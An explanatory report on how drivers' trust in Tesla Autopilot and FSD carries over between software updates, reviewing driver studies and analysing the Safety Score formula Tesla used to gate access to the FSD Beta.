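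Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. They had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. When someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was typically 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but at about half the rate given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining old beliefs with new evidence.

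*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that 67.3% of the time, people's stated belief did not change after they learned whether the AI had been right. When it did change, it did so at close to the recommended rate. Change was more likely when the outcome was further from what the person expected. Some of the unchanged answers may hide small changes or rounding, so this does not prove that people learned nothing. But if drivers behave similarly, an owner's trust could stay the same through weeks of uneventful driving and then change sharply after one frightening incident.

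*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust after an update had made an AI system worse. According to *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), people may trust a system less and feel less satisfied with it when its behaviour contradicts their mental model. The same driver can therefore keep trusting a system before noticing a change and trust it less afterwards.

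### How much should old miles count?

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A driver covered 4,000 miles on the old version and saw 2 critical failures, or one every 2,000 miles. The new version is worse and fails once every 500 miles, but the driver doesn't know this. The driver pools old and new experience, with a weight w for each old mile. After m miles on the new version, the driver's average estimate of the failure rate is:

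estimated rate = (2w + m/500) ÷ (4,000w + m)

Suppose the old version failed twice in 4,000 miles and the new one fails once every 500 miles. If old miles count fully (w = 1), the estimated failure rate reaches one in 1,000 miles after 2,000 new miles, because 2 old failures and 4 new ones make 6 failures in 6,000 miles. If old miles count for a tenth (w = 0.1), it takes 200 new miles, because the weighted total is then 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 failures in 400 + 200 = 600 miles. In general, it takes 2,000 × w new miles.

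For someone who drives 1,000 miles a month, that is the difference between two months and about six days. During those two months, the driver has to catch about four critical failures while expecting far fewer, and by the end the driver's estimate of the failure rate is still only half the true rate.

The formula has the same structure as Biswas and colleagues' benchmark, in which a starting belief counts as a certain number of past observations. Lowering w amounts to treating fewer of those observations as relevant.

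The calculation does not show that drivers should always discount old miles heavily, because it uses averages, while each driver experiences individual failures at unpredictable times. If failures occur at random, about 67% of drivers would see none in their first 200 miles on the worse version. The table shows how the estimate changes in that case and after one early failure.

| Experience on the new version | Old miles count fully | Old miles count for a tenth |
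|---|---|---|
| 200 miles, no failure | one in 2,100 miles | one in 3,000 miles |
| 100 miles, one failure | one in about 1,370 miles | one in about 420 miles |

Drivers who give less weight to miles driven before an update adjust their trust faster in response to what happens afterward. This does not in itself make them more cautious, because a driver who has good luck after the update can end up trusting the car more than before, even if it has become four times worse.

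Discounting miles driven on the old version can also make drivers overreact to a failure. Suppose the new version is as good as the old one and fails at mile 100 by chance. A driver who counts the old miles fully now expects a failure about every 1,370 miles, which is not far from the true rate, while a driver who discounts them expects one every 420 miles, nearly five times the true rate.

### When carryover is reasonable

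Trust can reasonably carry over between versions because successive versions often share most of their behaviour. If the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues proposed is close to 1, the new version also succeeds at nearly everything the driver saw the old one do well. After a fix to the parking software, for example, the driver still has reason to trust lane-keeping that has worked well for two years. Resetting trust to zero would mean expecting the car to fail everywhere, despite the driver's good evidence that it won't.

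A driver who is equally suspicious of every manoeuvre after an update can't give extra attention to the places where it would help, such as a construction zone. Some drivers this suspicious would stop using the system, and then they would learn nothing about the new version.

However, the driver usually doesn't know where the versions differ. The old record may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because two failures in 4,000 miles is a small sample even for judging the old version. With a Level 2 system, overtrust is also more dangerous than undertrust.

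How much trust drivers should carry over after an update depends on what changed. When Tesla removed the rolling stop, owners could reasonably keep all their expectations except the one about all-way stops. When version 11 replaced the highway software, they had reason to discount their highway experience heavily and keep most of what they knew about city streets. If a company retrains the whole network, as Tesla describes for version 15, drivers can't be sure that any particular part of their experience still fully applies, though some of it probably does.

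The harm from carrying over too much trust also depends on the kind of failure. If the new version brakes jerkily at every other junction, the driver will find out within a day, and little harm is done. But no way of counting miles driven on the old version will reveal that the new one runs a red light once in 20,000 miles, so the driver has to keep watching.

After an update, drivers could reasonably treat old failures and old successes differently. They could stay wary at a roundabout where the previous version braked badly until the new version has handled it well, and trust the new version only provisionally at a junction that always went well before. They would then be needlessly wary at some places that the update fixed.

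How long a driver should stay wary after an update depends on how often the old version failed at that spot. If it braked badly one time in five, ten clean passes on the new version are fairly good evidence of a fix, because the old version had only about an 11% chance of making ten in a row. If it braked badly one time in fifty, ten clean passes are almost no evidence of a fix, because the old version had about an 82% chance of making them too.

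## What studies of drivers have found

The evidence on carryover described so far comes mostly from games, plant simulations and first drives in automated cars. Researchers at the University of Iowa have studied updates to driver assistance itself. Kim (2024), in *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, a doctoral dissertation, measured how well drivers understand an updated system and, separately, how confident they are that they understand it. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.)

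### Confidence and understanding

In Kim's first study, the effect of trying a new system depended on what the system did. Drivers who had experienced a system that warned of collisions or stepped in to prevent them were more confident that they understood it, but they did not understand it better. Drivers who had experienced a system that helped to control the car as it drove understood it better, but were not necessarily more confident.

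The reason may be how much drivers see of each system at work. A system that helps with steering or speed can be active for minutes at a time, so drivers can watch what it does. A collision system doesn't intervene on most drives. When it does, the driver sees one success and learns little about when it would not intervene. Kim's results fit this explanation but do not establish it.

A driver can learn a fair amount about how a new version of FSD changes lanes by watching it for an afternoon. But a driver who has seen version 14 pull over for one ambulance may feel sure of how that function works without knowing whether the car would also pull over for a police car on the other side of the road.

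In the second study, Kim looked at what drivers carry over from a familiar system to a new one. Drivers understood the new system better when it shared features with the old one, and had difficulty when information was inconsistent between the two. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a box-sorting game, where players did better when an update kept the rule they had learned than when it broke that rule.

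When Tesla turned off Brake Confirm by default, drivers could still end automated driving by braking, but their habit of pressing the brake to start it was out of date. Such a driver has a problem only with the part that changed.

Kim measured drivers' understanding and their confidence in that understanding, neither of which is the same as trust in the car. For example, a driver can be quite sure that a system handles roundabouts badly and therefore not trust it there.

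### Simple and complicated updates

A related Iowa project, sponsored by Toyota's safety research centre, compared a simple update with a complicated one. *Public Education on Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), a review for Minnesota's transport department, reproduces the Iowa institute's summary of the results. In the first part, the researchers updated a simulated car's software without training the drivers. Adding automatic braking left fairly small gaps in drivers' understanding. The complicated update, which automated more of the driving and so changed the driver's role, left larger gaps and made the system difficult to use safely.

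The researchers used these results to design teaching materials, including information about the driver's responsibility, and tested them in the second part. The materials helped when the update was complicated, but could lower drivers' confidence in their own understanding when it was simple.

If trying a collision system makes people more confident without making them better informed, some of their confidence is unjustified, and losing it makes their confidence better match their knowledge. The drop in confidence would be a problem only if the materials caused doubt in drivers who had understood the system correctly.

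The dissertation and the Toyota project come from overlapping groups of researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be. *Toyota Consumer Education* describes a planned third part, in which drivers return for several simulator visits and receive teaching at different points. John Gaspar, who directs human factors research at the institute, says the aim is to find the best times to teach people who have bought a new vehicle. Those times may differ for an owner whose three-year-old car changes after an overnight update.

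MnDOT also summarizes *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS Across Different Road Users* (2023), an online survey of 2,528 people. It grouped them by how well they understood adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance, and by how confident they were in that understanding. Both confident groups reported more trust in the systems than both unconfident groups, even though one of the confident groups understood them poorly. The confident people were also more likely to own cars with these systems, so familiarity may explain part of the difference. Still, if an update raises confidence without improving understanding, as Kim found with the collision system, trust could plausibly rise too.

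Ideally, a carmaker would know before releasing an update whether it is complicated enough that drivers need to be taught about it. *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure this. It describes a system as a network of connected components and compares the strength of the connections before and after an update, using two versions of adaptive cruise control as an example. The network also includes the driver as a component, which matters because an update that barely changes the machinery can still change a lot of what the driver has to do.

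The method measures how much the system changed, but the researchers would still have to show that higher scores go with more confusion among real drivers. It also seems to suit systems with separate parts better than recent versions of FSD. If Tesla retrains one large network, a diagram of the components may look the same before and after, even though the car drives differently.

Simulated updates let researchers control what changes and when, which nobody can do on the road. But a laboratory session can't reproduce the habits of someone who has commuted with the old version for two years. Participants also know researchers are studying them, and probably watch the car more closely than they would on the way to work.

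### Trust among early Autopilot owners

Tesla owners received a very large change in October 2015, when the company released Autopilot. In January 2016 it added Summon, which parks the car while the driver stands outside. Dikmen's 2017 University of Waterloo thesis, *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*, reports a survey of Tesla owners from April and May 2016, about six months after Autopilot's release. Of the 162 owners who took part, 121 finished the survey.

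The 109 Autopilot users rated their current trust in the system and the trust they remembered having when they first used it, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.83 at first use to 4.02. For the 99 Summon users, it rose from 3.11 to 3.80.

These figures suggest that owners came to trust a new ability within months of getting it. They are weaker evidence of how trust changed over that time, because owners gave both ratings in one sitting. Someone who is now comfortable with Autopilot may remember being more nervous at first than they were. The survey also did not measure how well Autopilot drove on each owner's roads, so an average of 4.02 could reflect good calibration or overtrust.

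Almost everyone in the survey still used the systems, and Dikmen points out that people who had stopped after a serious failure might have answered differently. The effect on the results could be large. Suppose 100 owners start with a trust rating of 3. After six months, 80 still use the system and rate their trust at 4, while 20 have given up and rate theirs at 1. A survey of current users would show a rise of 1 point, but the average rise among all 100 owners would be 0.4.

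About 62% of Autopilot users had seen the car do something unexpected at least once. Most of the 91 incidents they described were lane problems, in which the car swerved, tried to take an exit, or tried to cross lanes for no apparent reason, sometimes towards oncoming traffic. Almost all of these owners took over driving, and most turned Autopilot back on after passing the trouble spot.

Owners who had experienced an incident trusted Autopilot less than those who had not, but trust had risen in both groups. The owners with incidents also remembered trusting Autopilot less at the start. Dikmen says hindsight could explain this, but thinks it more likely that these owners had been warier from the start. A wary owner may notice more faults, count more events as faults and look for the system's limits.

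If that is right, owners' reports about a new version depend partly on the trust they had before it arrived. After the same update, a wary owner may report twice as many problems as a trusting one on the same road.

Initial and current trust were also moderately correlated, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Such a correlation would appear if initial trust carried over, but also if some drivers were generally more trusting or tended to choose high numbers on surveys.

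Trust was also correlated with how often drivers used Autopilot (0.52). Dikmen expects that trust leads people to use Autopilot more and that using it increases their trust. But Dikmen also cites a survey by Larsson (2012) in which drivers became more aware of the limits of adaptive cruise control the more they drove with it.

### Where owners look after an update

Dikmen also asked Tesla owners how they had learned about the features in the Autopilot and Summon updates, and they could name more than one source.

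| Source | Autopilot update | Summon update |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| Online forums | 74.3% | 71.7% |
| Websites | 29.4% | 28.3% |
| Company representatives | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| Friends | 3.7% | 7.1% |

About 70% of owners used at least two sources of information. Dikmen suggests that release notes leave owners with an incomplete understanding, so they go online to check what they have understood and to learn how the feature behaves for other drivers. For example, a note may warn that Autopilot can fail in some conditions, but drivers have to ask someone who has seen such a failure to find out what it looks like.

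The figure for forums is probably too high for Tesla owners in general, because Dikmen recruited participants through online forums and social media. The figure for release notes may also be too high, because these owners were enthusiasts and Autopilot was a famous new feature. An owner today may be much less curious about the latest of several small updates.

Owners consulted the manual only slightly more often than "rarely" to learn about their cars' features. Tesla's manual lists many of the situations in which a driver using FSD may have to intervene, so few owners may see those warnings unless they also appear elsewhere.

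About 94% of the respondents also called themselves above-average or expert computer users, and the survey relied on their own ratings of how well they understood Autopilot, which can be misleading. In a survey of 634 US drivers by Greenwood, Lenneman and Baldwin (2022), summarized by MnDOT, people who considered themselves technically sophisticated tended to be more confident about driver assistance but to know less about it, while those who considered themselves quick to adopt new technology tended to know more. Tesla's early customers could easily have belonged to both groups.

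### Interviews with 103 Tesla drivers

Between February and June 2022, researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands interviewed 103 Tesla drivers for an average of 78 minutes each. About four in five used both Autopilot and FSD Beta, and the rest had only Autopilot. On average they had used Autopilot for 27 months and FSD Beta for 8. Several papers draw on these interviews, so similar findings in two of them are not independent confirmation.

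Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, report that 93% of the Tesla drivers they studied trusted Autopilot and none distrusted it. For FSD Beta, 42% trusted it and 36% did not. Most of these drivers had both systems in the same car. Drivers can therefore trust two systems differently when the systems have different names and are used on different roads. They have far fewer cues for telling two versions of FSD apart.

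Drivers mentioned software updates in interviews as an influence on both trust and feelings of safety. One said, "I started to trust the technology more with each update", and described applauding in the car when it managed difficult left turns. Another said, "When they introduce something new, something else breaks." This driver accepted that an update could make the car safer in some ways but found that it also caused anxiety.

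Nordhoff and Hagenzieker used a program to count how often words for each influence on trust appeared near words for high or low trust in interviews with drivers. Words about software updates appeared near words for high trust 167 times and near words for low trust 5 times, the widest gap for any influence they examined. But the method is too crude to show that updates build trust. The word list for updates included "improve" and "improvement", and the interviewers had asked what Tesla's systems could do to support the drivers' trust. A driver who answered that the car would have to improve a lot could have added to the count for high trust.

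The same count was more mixed for feelings of safety. Words about updates appeared near words for feeling safe 180 times and near words for feeling unsafe 102 times. A driver can trust a company's software more with every release and still feel nervous on the first drive.

Tesla's release notes alone affected some drivers. One said that reading the long list of improvements strongly influenced how safe the car seemed. The interviewees generally felt that the notes helped them understand the system's abilities and limits. But a list of improvements doesn't show that the car has become safer on a particular driver's route, so a driver who feels safer after reading it has raised their expectations before testing them.

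### Predictability and failed expectations

One driver said that trust depended mostly on knowing what the car would do and then seeing it do that. Others found FSD Beta too unpredictable to feel safe. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker define predictability as the match between what a driver expects and what the automation does, so an update can reduce predictability without making the car worse. If a new version waits longer before turning left, the driver may find the first few turns alarming even if waiting is safer.

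In the model Nordhoff and Hagenzieker built from the interviews, drivers first judge whether the automation is capable, then whether it can carry out a manoeuvre safely. From this they develop trust, which makes them feel safe and affects how they use the system. Using it then informs how they next judge its abilities. After an update, the driver starts this loop with a judgement about the old software. The model is a plausible account of what drivers described, but the researchers have not tested the order of the steps.

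Drivers may also change how much they use the system after an update. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, list new software releases, and the bugs that come with them, among the reasons drivers gave for switching off FSD Beta. Some drivers used a new release for short periods to find its limits, while others stopped using the system for a while.

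Both reactions show that drivers don't always carry their old trust over to a new version without thinking. Some try the update on a quiet road for ten minutes first, while others wait a week to let other people check it. The researchers included a reason if it came up at least five times in the interviews, so these habits are real, but that threshold doesn't show how common they are.

A few short tests will reveal harsh braking or wandering in the lane, but they can also convince a driver that the version is reliable before any rare failure has had time to appear.

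The list also includes sudden hard braking without a good reason, which owners call phantom braking. Nordhoff and De Winter link it to Tesla's move from radar to a camera-only system, and report that the braking was part of why some drivers temporarily stopped using the automation. After the change, drivers who had learned how the car followed traffic with radar had reason to doubt that everything they had learned still applied.

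It is also hard to match interview answers to software versions. Drivers gave rolling through stop signs as one reason for disengaging FSD Beta, but Tesla began removing that behaviour in February 2022, the month the interviews started. A driver who complained about it in May could have been describing software that had been replaced months earlier. The researchers combined answers from drivers who had used different versions, so they can't say which version caused a particular loss of trust.

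### Complacency in drivers who knew better

*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that drivers became complacent with Autopilot as they gained experience, relaxing their eyes, hands and feet. Some failed to monitor the system, let their minds wander, hung weights on the steering wheel to drive hands-free, or slept. With FSD Beta, by contrast, drivers had to be ready for the system to do something unsafe at any moment, which made driving more stressful and more work.

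Drivers watched FSD Beta more closely than Autopilot. Autopilot was older and mostly worked on highways, while FSD Beta was unfinished and drove in towns, where more can go wrong. Either difference could explain why drivers paid more attention, so the comparison doesn't show that frequent updates keep drivers alert.

Drivers in 2022 watched FSD Beta closely because it failed often. As Tesla makes the software more reliable, drivers see fewer failures, so FSD may come to feel more like the Autopilot of 2022 and drivers may watch it less closely. Dikmen made a similar point in 2017, suggesting that frequent small failures may have kept early Autopilot owners attentive, though nobody would deliberately keep a system imperfect for that purpose.

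Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that most drivers correctly understood that they had to supervise both systems, but this did not prevent complacency or misuse. One driver had written an entire email while driving a Model X, knowing that its cabin camera did not monitor the driver, and said that this was impossible in a Model 3, where the camera did.

Others described a more gradual change. One said that after seeing the system work often enough, "my guard gets let down a little bit". Another had stopped keeping a foot near the brake, because in an emergency the car would usually be slowing down already. That expectation may have been accurate for the software the driver knew, but if an update made the car brake later, the driver still wouldn't have a foot near the brake.

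It is unclear how accurate the drivers' mental models were. When interviewers asked whether Autopilot made driving autonomous, 79% correctly answered no, but 17% answered yes. Three quarters agreed that Autopilot had no safety issues. Most drivers knew they had to supervise the car, but they did not necessarily know where it might fail.

Even so, the finding suggests that better release notes would only partly fix the problem. Drivers could learn from franker notes that a particular left turn needs more attention than before, but this would do little for a driver who already knows the risk and has got used to taking it.

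The Delft interviews share several weaknesses with Dikmen's survey. The researchers recruited people mostly through online groups for Tesla drivers and similar communities. Of the participants, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. People willing to talk about their cars for more than an hour are probably unusually interested in them. Participants also had to remember how their trust had changed, and some may have been reluctant to admit to misuse. The interviews are good evidence that these reactions exist and of how drivers explain them, but not of how common the reactions are among all FSD users.

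### What drivers perceive

Drivers can only learn from the parts of an update they notice. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) brings together four studies of how perception affects the mental models drivers form. In an earlier framework by Novakazi and colleagues (2021), the driving context limits what the car can do, and the car's abilities in turn affect drivers' mental models, how they control the car and how attentive they need to be.

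This order helps explain why two owners can form different impressions of the same update. An owner who drives only on highways may report that a version changed nothing, while one who crosses a city centre every day finds that the car drives very differently. Their reports differ because they have used the software in different places, not because either owner is careless.

Drivers may also notice changes that have little to do with how the car drives. One of the Delft interviewees trusted version 10 more than version 9 because the newer display was more detailed. A better display can help drivers see what the car has detected, which is a fair reason for somewhat more trust, but it is not evidence that the car will make better decisions. If Tesla changes the graphics and the driving in the same update, drivers may conclude from the better graphics that the driving has improved too.

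Some drivers lack a basic understanding of their car's automation. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) study how drivers become aware of which assistance functions their car has. Updates complicate this because they can change those functions.

### How researchers could isolate carryover

None of these studies isolates how trust carries over between two real versions of a driving system. Kim's second study comes closest, but it examined how drivers' understanding, not their trust, carries over from a familiar system to a new one. Dikmen compared remembered and current trust, and the Delft researchers asked drivers to look back over months of changing software. To isolate carryover, researchers would need people with different experience of an old version to use the same new one.

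A simulator experiment could fairly easily test whether drivers' experience with an old version affects their trust in a new one. Researchers would randomly give half of the participants a reliable old version and the other half an unreliable one, then switch everyone to the same new version without changing the name or the screen. If the groups still trusted the new version differently, the old version must be the reason. The researchers could then count how many drives it took for the difference to disappear.

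Tesla releases software in waves, so researchers could also compare owners on the road who get an update early with owners of the same car who are still waiting for it. They could ask both groups about their trust before the release, again after the early group had installed the update but before they had driven with it, and again a few weeks later. The early group's second answers would show what owners expected from old experience, release notes and other people's reports. The waiting owners' answers would show how much trust was changing without the update.

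This would work only if the order of the waves had little to do with who the owners were. Early-access drivers would make a poor comparison because they are not typical owners. If trust ratings varied as much as in Dikmen's survey, about 75 owners in each group would be enough to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference on the 5-point scale. They would need more if many people dropped out or if they wanted to compare different kinds of driver.

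In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety followed people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. It tested their understanding of the system at the start, after 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, and after six months. Each week, the drivers reported how far they had driven with the system and whether anything it did had confused them. Researchers could use the same schedule to follow drivers before and after an update, provided they also recorded which software version each car was running.

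They would also need to know how well both versions drove, to tell trust that sensibly persists from trust that has missed a regression.

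## The Safety Score that decided who got the beta

From late September 2021, Tesla gave each owner who applied for FSD Beta a Safety Score from 0 to 100 and let in the highest scorers first. The beta needed people who would watch unfinished software closely and step in quickly, but the score mostly measured how smoothly they drove the car themselves.

### From perfect scores to anyone who asked

About 2,000 drivers had the beta before Tesla introduced the score, according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*. On the night of 24–25 September 2021, Tesla released an update with a button for requesting access. Electrek's *Slow Teslas everywhere* (2021) complained that Tesla had promised a button to join the beta, not one to apply for it, and that some applicants had paid up to $10,000 for FSD, as much as five years earlier.

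The button opened a form with three checkboxes, which Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'* (2021) reproduced. Owners agreed that Tesla could collect and review their car's driving data, that they had to stay alert with their hands on the wheel, and that Tesla could take the beta away at any time. Tesla then looked at their previous 30 days of driving and scored at least the next seven days.

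For most owners, a week of good driving was not enough to get the beta. Musk said that the first few days would probably be for owners with a score of 100, "then 99, 98, etc.", and that Tesla would add about 1,000 owners a day, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk shares FSD Beta rollout strategy, V10.2 release date*. The Drive reported that only around 1,000 drivers had a perfect score. They appear to have received version 10.2 around 10 October, based on an account one of them wrote two weeks later, CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Beta Update* (2021). Teslarati reported that Tesla planned to send the next version, the short-lived 10.3, to owners with a score of 99 or more.

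The score required for the beta kept falling. Futurism reported that it was 98 for a time and that Musk had hinted in March 2022 that 95 would soon be enough. In June 2022, InsideEVs (2022) relayed a report that at least one owner with a score of 91 had received the beta. The score requirement ended in November 2022, when Musk announced that anyone in North America who had bought FSD could get the beta by requesting it on the car's screen.

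| Date | Score needed | Size of the beta |
|---|---|---|
| Before 25 September 2021 | None (Tesla picked the owners) | About 2,000 drivers |
| Around 10 October 2021 | 100 | About 1,000 more |
| Late October 2021 | 99 | No figure |
| January 2022 | Probably 98 | 53,822 cars |
| June 2022 | Reports of 91 | At least 100,000 cars |
| November 2022 | None | No figure |
| February 2023 | None | 362,758 cars |

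The figures for January 2022 and February 2023 come from recalls and are the most reliable. By January 2022, Tesla had added owners at roughly half the pace Musk had planned. The June figure is less certain. Musk wrote on 5 June that version 10.12.2 was going out to 100,000 cars, which could mean the whole beta or, as Futurism understood it, 100,000 additional cars.

Whichever reading is right, the strict thresholds covered only a small share of the eventual users.

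### The five factors

Tesla calculated the score from five things that the car's own sensors and software record:

- Forward collision warnings: how often, per 1,000 kilometres or miles, the car warns that it will probably hit something ahead unless the driver acts.
- Hard braking: the time spent slowing at more than 0.3 g (losing more than 6.7 mph in one second), as a percentage of the time spent slowing at more than 0.1 g.
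- Aggressive turning: the time with a sideways acceleration above 0.4 g, as a percentage of the time above 0.2 g.
- Unsafe following: the time spent less than one second behind the car in front, as a percentage of the time spent less than three seconds behind it. The car measures this only at 50 mph or more.
- Forced Autopilot disengagement: 1 if the car shut Autopilot off for the rest of a trip because the driver had received three warnings for inattention, and 0 otherwise.

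Below, "lock-out" refers to the last of these. The list did not include speeding or acceleration. Owners on Reddit said that flooring the accelerator at green lights did not affect their scores, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills*.

### The formula

Tesla's *Safety Score Beta*, a page for Canadian owners, gives the formula in kilometres. It first estimates the predicted collision frequency (PCF), the number of collisions to expect in 1.6 million kilometres, or about a million miles:

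PCF = 0.682854 × 1.023431^W × 1.127294^B × 1.019630^T × 1.001444^F × 1.317958^L

W is the number of collision warnings per 1,000 kilometres. B, T and F are the percentages for hard braking, aggressive turning and unsafe following, and L is 1 for a lock-out and 0 otherwise. A second formula turns the result into a score:

Safety Score = 115.382324 − 22.526504 × PCF

This is the 2021 formula in different units. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* gives the original in miles, for cars with software from 2021.32.10 onwards. Only the number for collision warnings differs, at 1.014495 for each warning per 1,000 miles. One warning per 1,000 kilometres equals about 1.609 per 1,000 miles, and 1.014495 to the power of 1.609 is 1.0234, so the two formulas agree. Tesla fitted both to the same 6 billion miles of driving by its cars, a figure Teslarati's *Tesla introduces Safety Score (Beta) system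 that incentivizes safe driving* gave when the score came out.

If a driver has zero on every factor, each power equals 1 and the PCF is 0.682854. Multiplying that by 22.526504 gives 15.38, and subtracting the result from 115.38 gives a score of 100. A perfect score therefore still means a predicted 0.68 collisions per million miles.

Suppose a driver is flawless except for one lock-out. The PCF rises to 0.682854 × 1.317958 = 0.900, and the day's score is about 95.1. Another driver has no lock-out, but 3% of their braking is hard. Their PCF is 0.682854 × 1.127294³ = 0.978, and their score is about 93.3.

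A hard-braking rate of about 2.3% lowered the Safety Score by as many points as a lock-out, which happened when a driver ignored the road until Autopilot shut itself off. For a driver who slows noticeably for 100 seconds in a day, that rate means 2.3 seconds of firmer braking, perhaps half of one sudden stop for a yellow light.

Tesla capped each of the other four factors, so it is possible to work out the most that each can cost by itself.

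| Only fault, at its worst | Day's score |
|---|---|
| Collision warnings (63.3 per 1,000 km) | 48.7 |
| Hard braking (7.4%) | 78.0 |
| Aggressive turning (17.1%) | 93.9 |
| Lock-out | 95.1 |
| Unsafe following (60%) | 98.6 |

In the last row, a driver who sat less than a second behind other cars on every motorway trip could still get a surprisingly high score of 98.6. In practice, a tailgater would also set off collision warnings and brake hard, and lose points for both. This overlap is probably why the number for following is so small, because the formula measures what each factor adds to the prediction once the others are known.

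The score that counted was an average of up to 30 daily scores, weighted by distance. If an owner drove the same distance each day, one lock-out in 30 otherwise perfect days would lower the average by 0.16 points, to about 99.8. A lock-out every day would lower it to 95.1, just above the threshold that Musk mentioned in March 2022. The score alone would not have excluded such an owner, but Tesla may have done so anyway, because it said on the request form that it was looking at driving data as well as the score.

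### How little the score says about supervision

Tesla told investors in its *Q3 2021 Update* (2021) that it was choosing drivers by "demonstrated driver safety and attentiveness". The Safety Score formula supports the claim about safety better than the claim about attentiveness.

Tesla left braking, turning and following distance out of the score while Autopilot was on, so a lock-out was the only sign of poor supervision that could lower it. A driver who looked away until the first warning, nudged the wheel and looked away again lost no points. A driver who hung a weight on the wheel, as some of the drivers in the Delft interviews did, also lost none as long as the car registered the weight as a hand. An owner who never used Autopilot could score 100 with no experience of supervising it.

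Tesla's score also excluded the first three seconds after Autopilot switched off, with good reason, because drivers shouldn't hesitate to take over for fear of losing points. But those seconds also show how well the driver was supervising. A driver who notices a problem early can take over gently, while one who notices late has to brake hard or swerve, and the score didn't reflect that difference.

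The Safety Score measured how people drove by hand, which is a different task from supervising automation. A smooth driver is always busy planning ahead and leaving space, while a supervisor mostly does nothing but has to spot a mistake by the system, perhaps after an hour without one. A careful driver may well be a careful supervisor too, but the score could not establish that.

Autopilot could even raise a score, because Tesla weighted each day's score by the miles driven, including those on Autopilot. Suppose an owner drives 20 miles by hand on Monday and scores 90. On Tuesday they drive 5 faultless miles by hand and 195 on Autopilot, and score 100. Their average is 99.1 when weighted by all 220 miles, but it would be 92 if weighted by only the 25 miles they drove by hand.

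Using Autopilot could also lower a driver's score, because on a day with little manual driving, one firm stop makes up a large share of the manual braking. This may be why some owners complained, as autoevolution (2021) reported, that using Autopilot lowered their scores.

### Driving for the score

Electrek's publisher, Seth Weintraub, drove extremely slowly for 20 miles to a busy suburb and scored 76. He thought he had lost points for false alarms on his own driveway. He then spent the evening driving at 55 mph on the highway, which annoyed nearly everyone around him, and finished the weekend with a score of 84.

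Another owner wrote on Twitter that he had reached a score of 95 by running yellow lights, rolling through stop signs and not braking for a cyclist who crossed against a red light. Jalopnik acknowledged that he might have been joking, and Business Insider could not confirm his claims. But the formula does reward most of this behavior. In *Tesla Rolls Out “FSD Beta Button” & “Safety Score”* (2021), CleanTechnica's editor, Zachary Shahan, wrote that he lost a point and a half after braking for a yellow light that he could not comfortably have coasted through.

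The magazine Consumer Reports tested this with its own Model Y. Letting the car slow from 25 mph to a stop was enough to reach 0.3 g, according to autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving*. Stops didn't feel even moderately hard until they reached 0.5 g. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Safety Score system could result in unsafe driving* described how testers trying to avoid "hard braking" ended up coasting through an intersection or failing to stop fully for a pedestrian. This is better evidence than the tweets because the testers weren't trying to get the beta or amuse an audience.

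Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the name "Safety Score". He called it a risk score, based on correlations like the scores insurers use, and added that correlation is not causation. Drivers who brake hard may crash more often because they follow too closely or look up too late. Those who stop braking hard by leaving more space become safer, but those who do it by running yellow lights improve their scores without reducing their risk.

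Missy Cummings, then director of the Humans and Autonomy Lab, asked on Twitter whether Tesla had consulted any human factors engineers. She wrote that the misuse of such measures was well documented, and that she expected accident investigations or lawsuits to reveal how the score's formula might contribute to crashes. The website autoevolution reported that she agreed the score might make driving more dangerous, which is somewhat stronger than what she tweeted.

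Vice described the problem using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Almost anyone can drive carefully for a month to earn a reward, and Vice pointed out that Tesla averaged only 30 days of driving, while the insurer Progressive tracks drivers for at least six months.

### What the gate may have achieved

In CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021), Shahan disagreed with the critics. He wrote that he was scanning the road better and preparing earlier for possible stops, and he expected that many other owners had learned to leave more space. He also admitted to being "hyper focused" on never touching the brake pedal and said he had heard of someone who ran a stop sign to protect a score, but he guessed that the good habits outweighed the bad ones.

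Tesla's finance chief, Zachary Kirkhorn, told analysts in October 2021 that almost 150,000 cars were using the score and that their drivers were 30% less likely to have a collision than drivers without it (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Says Safety Score Users Are 30% Less Likely To Crash*). He added that the chance of a collision differed several-fold between the top tier of scores and lower ones, according to a transcript of the call (StatementDog, 2021, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2021 Q3 法說會逐字稿*).

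The scored cars had covered more than 100 million miles. Tesla's formula would predict about 68 collisions over that distance even if every driver had been perfect, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 30%. The gap might instead reflect who the drivers were, since they had chosen to let Tesla grade them and most were taking extra care because they wanted the beta. Kirkhorn took the gap as a sign that the score was working, but comparing volunteers with everyone else can't separate the effect of the score from the kind of person who signs up for it.

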